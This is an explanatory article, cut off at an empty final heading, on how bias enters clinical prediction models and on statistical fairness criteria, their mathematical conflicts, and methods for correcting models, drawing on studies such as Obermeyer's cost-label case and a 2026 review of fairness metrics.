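# Statistical and causal approaches to reducing bias in clinical prediction models, and how to choose between them

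## What clinical prediction models do and how bias gets into them

A clinical prediction model is a rule or algorithm that uses a patient's data to estimate the probability that the patient has or will develop a condition. Doctors use such models to decide whom to scan, treat or refer. A model can work less well for some groups of patients than for others, and researchers have developed two families of methods for finding and reducing this problem. Statistical approaches compare a model's predictions or errors across groups defined by a sensitive attribute, such as race or sex. In causal approaches, researchers identify the pathways through which the attribute affects the prediction and decide whether those pathways are acceptable.

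Clinical prediction models are common in US hospitals. In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) estimated from 2,203 hospitals' survey answers that about 70% used AI to predict inpatients' risks in 2025 and 59% used it to identify high-risk outpatients. Checks for bias are less common. According to *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (2025), 56.9% of the hospitals that used machine learning in 2024 assessed all or most of their models for bias, up from 45% a year earlier.

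### From patient data to a decision

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) works through the example of ADNEX, a model used before surgery to estimate the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. To use that probability to choose between an advanced and a conservative operation, the surgeon needs a decision threshold, the predicted risk above which they opt for the advanced operation. A common recommendation for ADNEX is 10%.

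Choosing a threshold involves a judgement about harms. Let B be the benefit of acting on a patient who has the condition and H the harm of acting on one who does not. When a patient's risk equals the threshold t, the expected benefit and harm should balance, so t × B = (1 − t) × H, and H/B = t/(1 − t). At 10% the ratio is 1 to 9, so the surgeon accepts up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one that treats a cancer. Clinicians from different countries proposed thresholds for ADNEX from 5% (nineteen unnecessary operations per cancer treated) to 40% (one and a half). Van Calster and colleagues argue that the choice should rest on such medical grounds, not on which cut-off optimises some statistic.

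Ten invented patients are enough to define the usual measures of performance. The threshold here is 40%.

| Patient | Predicted risk | Treated? | Has the condition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | yes | yes |
| B | 70% | yes | yes |
| C | 60% | yes | no |
| D | 50% | yes | yes |
| E | 45% | yes | no |
| F | 35% | no | no |
| G | 25% | no | yes |
| H | 20% | no | no |
| I | 10% | no | no |
| J | 5% | no | no |

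The true positive rate, also called sensitivity, is the share of people with the condition whose risk exceeds the threshold, here three of four, or 75%. The false positive rate is the share of people without the condition whose risk exceeds the threshold, here two of six, or 33%. The positive predictive value is the share of treated people who have the condition, here three of five, or 60%. All three depend on the threshold. If doctors treated everyone with a risk of 20% or more, they would treat all four people with the condition and four of the six without it.

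Two other measures do not depend on a threshold. The AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. The model ranks 20 of the 24 such pairs in the table correctly, so its AUROC is 0.83. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. The five treated patients had an average predicted risk of 61%, and 60% of them had the condition; for the other five, the figures were 19% and 20%. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If every risk in the table were divided by 100, the AUROC would still be 0.83, but the predicted risks would be far too low and nobody would receive treatment.

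### How groups come to be treated differently

The simplest source of bias is training data that do not resemble the patients the model is used on. Face2Gene, a program that recognises Down syndrome from photographs of faces, was 80% accurate in Caucasian patients and 36.8% accurate in African patients. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic fairness in computational medicine*, attribute this to unrepresentative training images. Chakradeo, Huynh and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models*, cite a diabetes risk score developed using data from mostly White participants. As one would expect, the score underestimated risk for Black Americans, but it also overestimated risk for White Americans, which a shortage of White participants cannot explain.

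Unequal access to care introduces a subtler bias, because people who put off seeing a doctor have less complete records. In *Access to care improves EHR reliability and clinical risk prediction model performance*, Zink, Luan and Chen (2024) measured this using data on 134,513 people from All of Us, a US research programme that links health records to survey answers about delaying care or struggling to pay for it. For 29 of 37 conditions, people with such difficulties were more likely than others to report a condition that their records lacked. For hypertension, the diagnosis was missing for 47% of them, compared with 41% of people with standard care.

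Zink and colleagues then trained a model to predict new diagnoses of type 2 diabetes within two years. Its true positive rate was 66.4% for people with standard care, 58.2% for those with trouble paying and 57.0% for those who had delayed care. The AUROC did not differ significantly between the groups, so a hospital that checked only the AUROC would have missed the gap. Adding patient-reported conditions raised the rate among people with trouble paying to 69.4%, which suggests that missing information caused much of the problem. The exact size of the gap is less certain, because the sample contained only about 300 new diagnoses and people with poor access to care are less likely to be diagnosed.

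Access to care also affects who appears in the data. *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, by Coots, Linn and colleagues, discusses a score for the risk of dying in hospital with heart failure. In the data behind the score, Black patients died less often than others, contrary to what researchers expected. One possible reason is that patients who already see a cardiologist are much more likely to be admitted to a cardiology ward, and fewer Black patients see one. The Black patients who were admitted may have had unusually good care. If so, the score could underestimate the risk for Black patients at a hospital that serves people with less access.

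Bias can also enter through the label, the recorded outcome that a model is trained to predict. Label bias is an error in the label that differs between groups. It can arise from differences in testing, because developers commonly count a patient who never had a test as a patient without the disease. Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024), in *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*, compared emergency visits by Black and White patients at two US teaching hospitals, after matching them on age, sex, main complaint and urgency. At the Boston hospital, doctors ordered blood cultures, which detect serious infections, in 10.3% of White patients' visits and 9.5% of Black patients' visits. They ordered tests for troponin, a marker of heart damage, in 17.2% of White patients' visits and 19.3% of Black patients' visits. These gaps are small and differ in direction,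 so we can't predict which group a label will disadvantage without knowing the test. Chang and colleagues had no true diagnoses to compare with and could not measure the harm to any particular model.

Label bias is hard to notice because it affects both the model and the data used to evaluate it. Suppose patient G in the table belongs to a group that doctors seldom test, so G's record wrongly reads "no". The measured true positive rate rises from three of four to three of three, and the model appears to find every case only because G's diagnosis was missed.

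A model's inputs can contain similar errors. Xu and colleagues report that dangerously low blood oxygen went undetected about three times as often in Black patients, because pulse oximeters shine light through the skin and dark skin responds to that light differently. Chakradeo and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which biased predictions influence care, which in turn influences the next round of data.

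### A difference and an unfair difference

Some gaps in predicted risk between groups are correct because they reflect real differences. *What is Fair?* (Gao, Chou and colleagues, 2024) notes that multiple sclerosis is more common in women than in men, so a model that gave both sexes the same average risk would be wrong about both. In a lung cancer example from Coots and colleagues, estimated risk exceeded the recommended 2% screening threshold for 74% of Black, 62% of White, 36% of Hispanic and 35% of Asian participants in a US screening trial. They attribute the gap mainly to real differences in risk, and argue that to equalise screening rates, doctors would have to withhold scans from some Black people who stand to benefit.

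A model may correctly estimate a difference in risk that results from injustice. For example, researchers attribute racial gaps in lung cancer partly to unequal access to care and unequal exposure to carcinogens. Data can show that a gap exists, but calling it unfair requires a further judgement, either that the data are wrong or that the cause of the gap should not affect the decision at hand.

### Predicting cost in place of need

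The best-known case in the field depended on that judgement. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial model that US health systems used to choose patients for care management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra nursing attention and appointments. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers applied such tools to about 200 million people a year.

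The researchers obtained the model's inputs and scores, along with later health outcomes, for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White insured primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The model calculated a risk score from a year of insurance claims and did not use race as an input. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified automatically for the programme. The hospital asked the doctors of patients between the 55th and 97th percentiles to consider it for them.

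Obermeyer and colleagues compared Black and White patients with equal scores. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed more severe diabetes, hypertension, anaemia and kidney failure among Black patients at a given score.

This happened because the developers had chosen the next year's medical costs as the training label, to stand in for medical need. The model was well calibrated for cost. At the median score, Black patients went on to generate $5,147 in costs and White patients $4,995. But Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The proposed explanations are poverty, which keeps even insured people from getting care, and distrust and discrimination between patients and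 doctors. An accurate prediction of cost would therefore understate the needs of Black patients.

To gauge the effect, the researchers simulated a selection without the gap in illness by replacing healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the automatically selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used each patient's actual illnesses, information that no model has in advance. In a more realistic test, the researchers trained new models on the hospital's data, again without race, and changed only the label. Black patients then made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, 21.0% when it was avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays) and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. Even this last label comes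 from medical records, and the findings of Zink and colleagues suggest that those records would miss part of the need because some illness is undiagnosed.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. A new label that combined health with cost reduced the excess illness among Black patients at equal scores by 84%.

Ordinary audits would not have caught the bias in the original model. Black patients were 11.9% of the sample and 17.7% of those selected, so an auditor who compared selection rates might have concluded that the model favoured them. An auditor who checked calibration against cost would have found almost no difference by race. Doctors did not correct the bias either. Black patients were 19.2% of those who eventually enrolled, against 18.3% in a simulated random draw among patients with the same scores.

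### Drawing the causes

The account that Obermeyer and colleagues give is a claim about causes, and researchers draw such claims as causal graphs. Each variable is a point, and an arrow from one to another states that the first affects the second. A simplified graph of medical cost needs four variables:

```
race ------> access to care ------> cost
  .                                  ^
  .                                  |
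  . . . . . . . . age ---------------+
```

Access to care is a mediator, a variable through which one variable affects another. Race affects access, and access affects cost. Age is a confounder, which in this literature means a variable that affects the outcome and is associated with the sensitive attribute but not caused by it. The Black patients in the hospital's data were on average almost three years younger than the White patients, and age affects medical spending, but race does not cause age. The dotted line marks the association between race and age. A fuller graph would add illness, with an arrow to cost. The developers relied on that arrow and neglected the one from access to cost.

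Leaving out an arrow is also an assumption. This graph has no direct arrow from race to cost, and anyone who believes that doctors treat Black patients differently at the same level of access would have to add one.

How an analyst should treat a variable depends on whether it is a confounder or a mediator. Before Chang and colleagues matched their patients, White patients at the Boston hospital were 9.1 percentage points more likely than Black patients to have a complete blood count. After matching, the gap was 1.7 points. Part of the reduction reflects age, a confounder, since the median White patient was nine years older. The urgency score would be a mediator if triage nurses rate the same problem as less urgent in a Black patient, and matching on it would then hide part of the effect being studied. Chang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison without the score and found similar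 results.

Data alone seldom show which causal graph is right. Different graphs can fit the same data equally well, as Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus explain in a 2020 essay reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's university course reader, *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*. The modeller therefore has to use experiments and expert knowledge, and state the assumptions that remain.

Evaluating a model for bias therefore involves two questions. The first is whether its predictions or errors differ between groups, which can be answered from predictions, labels and group membership if the labels are sound. The second is why they differ, which requires a causal graph whose arrows can be justified.

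## Statistical fairness criteria and why they conflict

A statistical fairness criterion constrains how predictions, labels and the sensitive attribute occur together in the data. An auditor can check it from these data alone, without knowing why the groups differ. In the formulas below, A is the patient's group, Y is the label (1 if the record shows the condition, 0 if not), S is the predicted risk, and D is the decision (1 if S exceeds the decision threshold). P(D = 1 | A = a) is the share of group a for whom the model recommends action. The expression after the bar specifies which patients are counted.

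Researchers have proposed dozens of criteria, and a developer choosing among them must decide early whether to trust the label. In *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*, Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2026) favour criteria that ignore the label where it may reflect inequities such as unequal access to care. They consider comparing the model's performance across groups justified where the label is an acceptable record of who was ill.

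### Criteria that ignore the label

Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, requires equal rates of positive predictions across groups: P(D = 1 | A = a) = P(D = 1 | A = b). A model that predicts which heart failure patients will need hospital care would have to flag the same share of men and women. Even a model that made no mistakes would violate demographic parity if the outcome were more common in one group. Gao and colleagues report that health researchers seldom use this criterion for that reason.

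Conditional statistical parity requires equal rates only among patients who are alike in some legitimate respect Z: P(D = 1 | Z = z, A = a) = P(D = 1 | Z = z, A = b). In the heart failure example, men and women of the same age with the same existing conditions would be equally likely to be flagged. The result depends heavily on which variables the developer includes in Z.

Obermeyer and colleagues found bias against Black patients in a cost-based model. Matos and colleagues suggest that a fairness criterion that doesn't use outcome labels might have revealed this bias earlier. Whether it would have depends on the criterion. Demographic parity would not have revealed the bias, because the model selected Black patients at a higher rate than White patients. Conditional parity, which compares selection rates among patients with the same value of Z, would probably have missed it too if Z were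 past spending. If Z were the number of chronic conditions, conditional parity would probably have caught the bias, because Black patients cost less than equally ill White patients and so tended to score lower.

Conditional parity can also help when the label is reliable, as the biopsy result is in Matos and colleagues' example of a model that guides prostate biopsies. If referral rates still differ between groups after an analyst accounts for known risk factors, the model may be picking up a risk factor nobody had considered, or the patients in the data may be unrepresentative.

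### Criteria that take the label as correct

Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates: P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A = b). The model is then equally likely to detect the disease in people who have it, whichever group they belong to. This criterion suits settings where a missed diagnosis is the worst error. Gao and colleagues cite models for reading chest X-rays that missed disease more often in several under-served groups, such as Hispanic women.

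Equalised odds also requires equal false positive rates: P(D = 1 | Y = 0, A = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = 0, A = b). Gao and colleagues give the example of rapid COVID-19 screening in emergency departments, where a missed case goes without proper monitoring and a false alarm leads to needless tests.

Predictive parity requires equal positive predictive values across groups: P(Y = 1 | D = 1, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, A = b). Flagged patients in either group are then equally likely to have the outcome. If a hospital readmission model had a lower positive predictive value in older patients, a larger share of flagged older patients than of flagged younger patients would receive follow-up they did not need.

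Calibration within groups requires P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = s for every risk s and every group a. For example, 20% of the women with a predicted risk of 20% should have the condition, and the same should hold for men. This matters most where guidelines tie treatment to fixed risk thresholds, as they do for heart disease.

Chouldechova (2017) points out in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that a calibrated model can still violate predictive parity. The positive predictive value is an average over everyone above the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 10%, and the patients above it have risks near 12% in one group and near 40% in the other. The positive predictive values will then be about 12% and 40%, even though every individual risk is correct.

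AUROC parity requires the model to rank patients equally well within each group. For two random patients i and j from the same group, P(Sᵢ > Sⱼ | Yᵢ = 1, Yⱼ = 0) should not depend on the group. Matos and colleagues cite a study of the deterioration index sold by Epic, a health record software company. The index estimates the risk that an inpatient will die or need intensive care or a ventilator. The researchers divided each group's AUROC by that of a reference group. The ratio was above 1 for most groups but 0.93 for patients of unknown ethnicity. A model can have equal AUROCs across groups and still overstate risk throughout one of them.

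None of these five criteria weighs a missed case against a needless treatment. Net benefit does:

NB = TP/N − [t/(1 − t)] × FP/N

Here TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives among N patients, and t is the threshold. The weight t/(1 − t) is the ratio of harm to benefit used to choose the threshold. For the ten invented patients in the previous section, with three true positives, two false positives and a threshold of 40%, net benefit is 0.3 − (0.4/0.6) × 0.2 = 0.17. This is equivalent to treating 17 people in every 100 correctly and nobody needlessly. Treating all ten patients, or none of them, would give a net benefit of 0.

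Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, show that this formula misleads when analysts compare groups. A policy of treating nobody has a net benefit of 0 in every group, although it does more harm where the disease is more common. Their subgroup net benefit restores a term for the prevalence π, the share of the group with the condition:

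sNB = 1 − π + λ × (TP/N − [t/(1 − t)] × FP/N)

The factor λ is the treatment's effectiveness, from 0 (useless) to 1 (fully effective). The result is 1 for a group with no burden from the disease and 0 for a group in which everyone has the disease and nobody gets treatment.

Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues applied the measure to a model of five-year diabetes risk in 477,558 participants of UK Biobank, a large research cohort. They used a threshold of 15% and a λ of 0.58, the reported effect of one prevention programme. With no programme, subgroup net benefit was 9,801 per 10,000 for White participants and 9,380 for Asian participants. Using the model to decide whom to refer raised these figures to 9,808 and 9,435, which narrowed the gap by 48. Referring a random 5% of people also narrowed the gap, by 25, but made both groups worse off, so an analyst who looked only at the gap would have mistaken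 it for an improvement.

### The conflict in numbers

Suppose a model has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 10% in each of two groups of 1,000 people. The condition affects 10% of Group 1 and 30% of Group 2.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People with the condition | 100 | 300 |
| True positives | 80 | 240 |
| False positives | 90 | 70 |
| Share the model flags | 17% | 31% |
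| Positive predictive value | 80/170 = 47% | 240/310 = 77% |

The model satisfies equalised odds but violates demographic parity and predictive parity. More than half of the people it flags in Group 1 are healthy, compared with fewer than a quarter in Group 2, because Group 1 has more healthy people who can be flagged wrongly and fewer sick people who can be flagged correctly.

The link between these quantities follows from their definitions. Let p be the prevalence, TPR and FPR the true and false positive rates, and PPV the positive predictive value. True positives make up p × TPR of the group and false positives (1 − p) × FPR, so the ratio of false to true positives is

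(1 − PPV)/PPV = [(1 − p) × FPR]/[p × TPR]

Solving for the false positive rate gives

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR

To give Group 1 the same positive predictive value as Group 2 (77.4%) without changing the true positive rate, the model would need a false positive rate in Group 1 of (1/9) × (70/240) × 0.8, or about 2.6%. That is about 23 false alarms among 900 healthy people, instead of the current 90. Raising the threshold would not work because it would also lower the true positive rate. The developer would need a better model for Group 1, which may require information that nobody has collected.

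The developer could also equalise the positive predictive values by making the model worse for Group 2. Lowering that group's positive predictive value to 47% while keeping its true positive rate unchanged would raise its false positive rate to 38.6%, and doctors would treat 270 healthy people in the group instead of 70. This would achieve predictive parity without benefiting anyone.

### The general results

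Chouldechova derived this identity while studying COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to be rated high risk. The developer, Northpointe, replied that the score satisfied predictive parity. Both claims were true of the data. In Chouldechova's sample, 51% of Black and 39% of White defendants reoffended. When prevalence differs between groups, an imperfect score that satisfies predictive parity cannot also have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate in both groups.

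*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for predicted risks, without a threshold. It requires calibration within each group, and also requires that the average predicted risk be the same in both groups among people with the condition, and the same in both groups among people without it. Call these averages y and x, and let p be the prevalence in a group. If the model is calibrated, the predicted risks in a group add up to the number of people who have the condition. Dividing by the size of the group gives (1 − p)x + py = p, or x = [p/(1 − p)] × (1 − y). Since x and y must be the same in both groups, prevalences of 10% and 30% would require x to be both 1/9 and 3/7 of (1 − y). This is possible only if y = 1 and x = 0, which means that the model predicts every person's outcome with certainty.

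Kleinberg and colleagues illustrate this conflict with a test for carriers of a disease that is more common among women. Any imperfect test must have at least one of three faults: its risk estimates are systematically wrong for at least one sex, it gives non-carriers of one sex a higher average risk than non-carriers of the other, or it gives carriers of one sex a higher average risk than carriers of the other.

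The theorem has two exceptions, perfect prediction and equal prevalence. Perfect prediction is unattainable for most clinical outcomes. Equal prevalence makes the three conditions compatible but does not guarantee a useful model, since a model that assigned everyone the average risk would satisfy all three.

Dropping a condition can also resolve the conflict. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) notes that equal opportunity and predictive parity can both hold when prevalences differ, provided that false positive rates may differ too. For example, with the improved model for Group 1, both groups have a true positive rate of 80% and a positive predictive value of 77%, but their false positive rates are 2.6% and 10%.

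Predicted risks are more constrained. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) considers three conditions: the risks have the same distribution in both groups; they have the same distribution in both groups among people with the same outcome; and a given risk corresponds to the same frequency of the outcome in both groups. When prevalence differs between the groups, no informative but imperfect risk score can satisfy any two of these conditions. Researchers on educational and employment tests had found similar conflicts by the 1970s.

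A hospital that uses one calibrated model and one threshold should therefore expect unequal error rates. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example in which prevalence is 50% in group A and 30% in group B. At a 50% threshold, the positive predictive values are close, at 73.1% and 68.5%. But the false positive rates are 26.7% and 9.3%, and the model misses 28.2% of cases in group A and 52.6% in group B.

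Lowering the threshold to 30% for group B alone brings its error rates almost level with group A's, but by the identity above, its positive predictive value falls to about 54%. If 50% was the right threshold, a needless treatment does as much harm as a needed one does good, so treating patients in group B with risks between 30% and 50% would harm them on average.

### Almost equal

Hospitals rarely need rates to match exactly. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that even approximate versions of their conditions require nearly equal prevalence or nearly perfect prediction, but their theorem does not show how much a realistic tolerance would help. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) counts the arithmetically possible combinations of false positive rate, false negative rate and positive predictive value. It finds many combinations when gaps between groups of up to five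 percentage points are allowed on all three measures and prevalences differ by less than 20 points.

The two invented groups, whose prevalences differ by exactly 20 points, illustrate this. If the true positive rate is 80% in both groups and the false positive rate is 2% in Group 1 and 7% in Group 2, the positive predictive values are 82% and 83%, and no gap exceeds five points. But a healthy person in Group 2 is still more than three times as likely to receive a false alarm as one in Group 1, and achieving these rates takes a considerably more accurate model than the one in the table.

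The result is less encouraging for medicine than for other fields, because Bell and colleagues found fewer workable combinations when prevalence was low, as it is for many diseases. In their tests on real data, they used the true outcomes to search for sets of people whose selection would meet the criteria. A model may be unable to find such a set using only the information available before the outcomes are known.

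Matsui Smola and Smola proved that if two groups' data differ at all, a model can satisfy every criterion on a finite list and still violate another, even when prevalence is equal. However, they count any comparison of averages between groups as a criterion, so a violation may be a difference that no doctor would consider unfair. Because a long enough audit will always find some difference, a hospital has to decide which differences matter.

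### What the 2026 review recommends

The most thorough attempt to sort fairness criteria for clinical use is a review by Matos and colleagues, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in May 2026. They searched five databases for English-language work from January 2014 to October 2024 and included 42 studies, 23 of which they found by following up references. The studies yielded 63 fairness metrics, of which 15 do not use the outcome label and 48 compare performance between groups. Only 19 of the 63 were designed for health care. Only one, subgroup net benefit, measures clinical utility, meaning whether decisions based on the model do more good than harm.

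Matos and colleagues sorted the metrics into three levels of advice. These are their verdicts on the criteria defined above, along with one other common measure:

| Criterion | Verdict | Condition or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional statistical parity | Recommended | If the legitimate factor is not expected to interact with the sensitive attribute |
| AUROC parity | Recommended | If paired with a measure of calibration |
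| Subgroup net benefit | Recommended | If there is a clear clinical rationale |
| Demographic parity | Use with caution | Only where risk does not differ between groups and the threshold is appropriate |
| Equal opportunity | Use with caution | Report it together with false positive rates |
| Predictive parity | Use with caution | Report it together with the share of unflagged patients who are healthy |
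| Calibration within groups | Use with caution | Show a calibration plot for each group and add a measure of ranking |
| Equalised odds | Inadvisable | It is unclear how to combine the two error rates into one figure |
| Gap in overall accuracy | Inadvisable | It treats all errors alike and can favour a flawed model |

Matos and colleagues object to equalised odds mainly because it combines two rates into a single number. A hospital that reports both rates side by side has the same information, and they accept that. They call equal calibration desirable in principle but are cautious about it because there are no agreed instructions for measuring it. They recommend subgroup net benefit, although it comes from a single paper and they say it needs further testing.

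In their review, Matos and colleagues excluded causal criteria that require counterfactual predictions (estimates of what a model would have predicted had a patient belonged to another group), so their rankings do not show whether a causal criterion would do better. They based the rankings on qualitative judgement and did not test how the metrics behave on data.

Researchers rarely report how uncertain a fairness metric is, which is a practical weakness in most of the field. If 100 people in a group have the condition and the model finds 80 of them, the 95% confidence interval for the true positive rate runs from roughly 72% to 88%. A gap of five points between two such groups could easily be chance. Groups defined by race, sex and age together usually include even fewer people with the condition.

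Few developers of prominent models have addressed this conflict. In *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Rountree, Lin and colleagues (2025) reviewed 45 highly cited papers on predicting cardiovascular disease or severe COVID-19 and found none that evaluated a fairness metric. They defined the term narrowly, though. Comparisons of AUROC across sex or race were fairly common, and Matos and colleagues would count those as a fairness metric.

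### Equal performance or a minimum for every group

All the criteria above except subgroup net benefit require some measure to be equal across groups. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that such equality is the wrong goal in medicine because a developer can reach it by "levelling down", or making the model worse for the group it serves best.

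Suppose a model finds 90 of every 100 lung cancers in White patients and 70 of every 100 in Black patients. Finding 80 in each group would satisfy equal opportunity, but so would finding 70 in each, or none. Developers usually choose the most accurate model that meets the criterion. Accuracy falls least when the changes are to patients near the threshold, whose predictions are the least certain, and both groups include such patients. The most accurate way to equalize the rates is therefore to flag some more Black patients and stop flagging some White patients. Some of the White patients who are no longer flagged have cancer, and missing it does not help any Black patient.

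Mittelstadt and colleagues propose a minimum rate for every group. If the minimum true positive rate were 80%, the developer would have to find ten more of every 100 cancers in Black patients, and the other group's rate could stay at 90%. This would produce more false positives, which they consider acceptable in cancer screening because a missed cancer does much more harm than an unnecessary scan. They would use parity measures as warning signs that a model may be harming one group, but not to choose a model.

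Matos and colleagues also prefer a minimum level of performance for each group to parity "at all costs". Chris Russell is an author of both papers, so this is not independent support. They add that a gap of 0.10 in AUROC may mean something quite different between 0.90 and 0.80 than between 0.70 and 0.60. Both groups would meet a minimum of 0.75 in the first case and neither would in the second, while a parity rule treats the two cases alike.

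Minimum standards are also easier to combine than equality requirements. The model in the table violates predictive parity, but in both groups it meets a minimum true positive rate of 75%, a maximum false positive rate of 10% and a minimum positive predictive value of 45%. Prevalence still limits which standards a model can meet together. Raising the minimum positive predictive value to 70% would require a false positive rate below 4% in Group 1, whereas Group 2 already meets that standard.

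However, a minimum standard allows any gap between groups that meet it, and Matos and colleagues concede that unequal benefit can be a problem even when every group gains from a model. Performance tends to decline after a model enters use, and the groups that gained least may be the first to stop benefiting. Matos and colleagues cite a ten-year study of models that predicted surgical complications at US veterans' hospitals. The gap in accuracy between Black and White patients widened for the pneumonia model because its performance declined more for Black patients. A hospital that checked only whether each group met the minimum could miss such a trend until one group fell below it.

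The case against levelling down is also weaker when capacity is limited. Mittelstadt and colleagues object to losses that bring no gain to anyone else, but if a health service can provide only a limited number of scans, a scan withheld from one group can go to another. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues modelled this for lung cancer screening with places for 3% of the population. They varied the thresholds for the most deprived fifth of people and for everyone else, and compared the policies with the best available trade-offs. Across those policies, subgroup net benefit in the most deprived fifth varied by 4.2 per 10,000 while overall net benefit varied by only 0.8, so in this example giving priority to the worst-off group reduced overall net benefit very little.

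Someone also has to set the minimum, and Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that there is no objective point at which additional false positives become too many. A minimum doesn't protect against label bias either, because label bias can raise the measured true positive rate above the minimum even when the actual rate is below it.

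## Correcting a model to meet a statistical criterion

A developer who finds an unacceptable gap between groups can change the training data (pre-processing), the way the model learns (in-processing), or the way doctors use its output (post-processing). All three approaches require the developer to know each patient's group in the data.

### Before training

Reweighing leaves patients' records as they are but makes some of them count for more during training. A patient from group a with label y receives the weight

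w(a, y) = [P(a) × P(y)]/P(a, y)

The numerator is the share of patients who would have this combination of group and label if the two were unrelated. The denominator is the share who actually have it. For the two invented groups of 1,000 people in the previous section, where the condition affects 10% of Group 1 and 30% of Group 2, the weights are:

| | People | P(a, y) | P(a) × P(y) | Weight | Weighted count |
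|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, condition | 100 | 5% | 10% | 2.00 | 200 |
| Group 1, no condition | 900 | 45% | 40% | 0.89 | 800 |
| Group 2, condition | 300 | 15% | 10% | 0.67 | 200 |
| Group 2, no condition | 700 | 35% | 40% | 1.14 | 800 |

After weighting, 20% of each group has the condition, so the model no longer learns that one group is at higher risk. Weighting helps if the original difference came from biased diagnosis or sampling. If the difference is real, the model will tend to overestimate risk in Group 1 and underestimate it in Group 2.

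Reweighing does not guarantee that the finished model meets any criterion. The review *Algorithmic bias in surgical risk prediction models* (2026) describes a reweighed model that had the most balanced results of those compared but still gave positive predictions to one group at about half the rate of the other.

### During training

Ordinary training looks for the model with the smallest loss, a measure of how far its predictions are from the labels. A developer can add a penalty for differences between groups and minimise

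loss + λ × gap

For demographic parity, the gap could be the squared difference between the groups' average predicted risks. For equal opportunity, it could be the same squared difference, calculated only among people who have the condition. λ sets how much accuracy the developer will give up to shrink the gap, and setting λ = 0 gives ordinary training.

Unlike a penalty, which only discourages a gap, constrained training sets a maximum gap and minimizes the loss within that limit. One common algorithm, exponentiated gradient reduction, trains a series of models, each time changing how much each patient counts in training to reduce the remaining gap. Each final prediction comes from one of these models, chosen at random, so two identical patients can receive different predictions.

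Adversarial training uses two models. One predicts the outcome, and the other (the adversary) predicts the patient's group from the first model's predictions or internal calculations. Training rewards the first model for accurate predictions and penalises it when the adversary predicts the group well. This pushes the first model towards demographic parity if the adversary receives only the predictions, or towards equalised odds if it also receives the outcome label.

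The results of adversarial training can depend heavily on the random numbers it starts from. *Gender bias in the diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease* trained its models from 100 starting points and kept the run with the best combination of performance and fairness. The best of 100 runs will usually look better than a typical run, so a hospital that trained a model only once should expect worse results.

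A developer can also try to improve predictions for the worst-off group instead of aiming for equality between groups. Group distributionally robust optimisation gives each group a weight. The algorithm repeatedly multiplies each weight by exp(η × the group's loss), where η controls how fast the weights change, and then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Groups with poor predictions therefore count for more as training proceeds. This method is closer than a parity penalty to the minimum standard that Mittelstadt and colleagues favour. But extra weight cannot supply missing information. According to a research summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a model may do worse in one group because that group's measurements are noisier or its recorded outcomes are biased, and fixing this may take more and better data.

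### After training

Using a different threshold for each group changes only the decision rule. To equalise true positive rates, a hospital lowers the threshold for the group whose cases the model misses more often. The hospital needs only predicted risks, labels and group membership, so it can use this method with a purchased model whose workings are secret. However, staff must know the group of every new patient, and two patients with the same predicted risk may receive different care if they belong to different groups.

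Equalised odds requires both the true and false positive rates to match across groups, and one threshold per group is usually not enough to achieve this. The standard solution is to randomise some decisions. Suppose that at a false positive rate of 10%, a model finds 80% of cases in Group 1 and 90% in Group 2. The hospital could ignore the model for a random eighth of Group 2 and flag a random 10% of those patients. Group 2's false positive rate would stay at 10%, and its true positive rate would fall to 7/8 × 90% + 1/8 × 10% = 80%. This achieves equalised odds but does not improve predictions for Group 1. Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024), in *FAIM*, object to changing individual predictions at random without a clinical reason.

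Recalibration by group corrects the predicted risks themselves. If 15% of women with a predicted risk of 10% turn out to have the condition, the developer changes 10% to 15% for women, and does the same at other levels of risk. The model still ranks women in the same order, so the AUROC among women does not change. After recalibration, a given threshold corresponds to the same actual risk in every group, but error rates will usually still differ between groups with different prevalences.

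### What tests on health data have found

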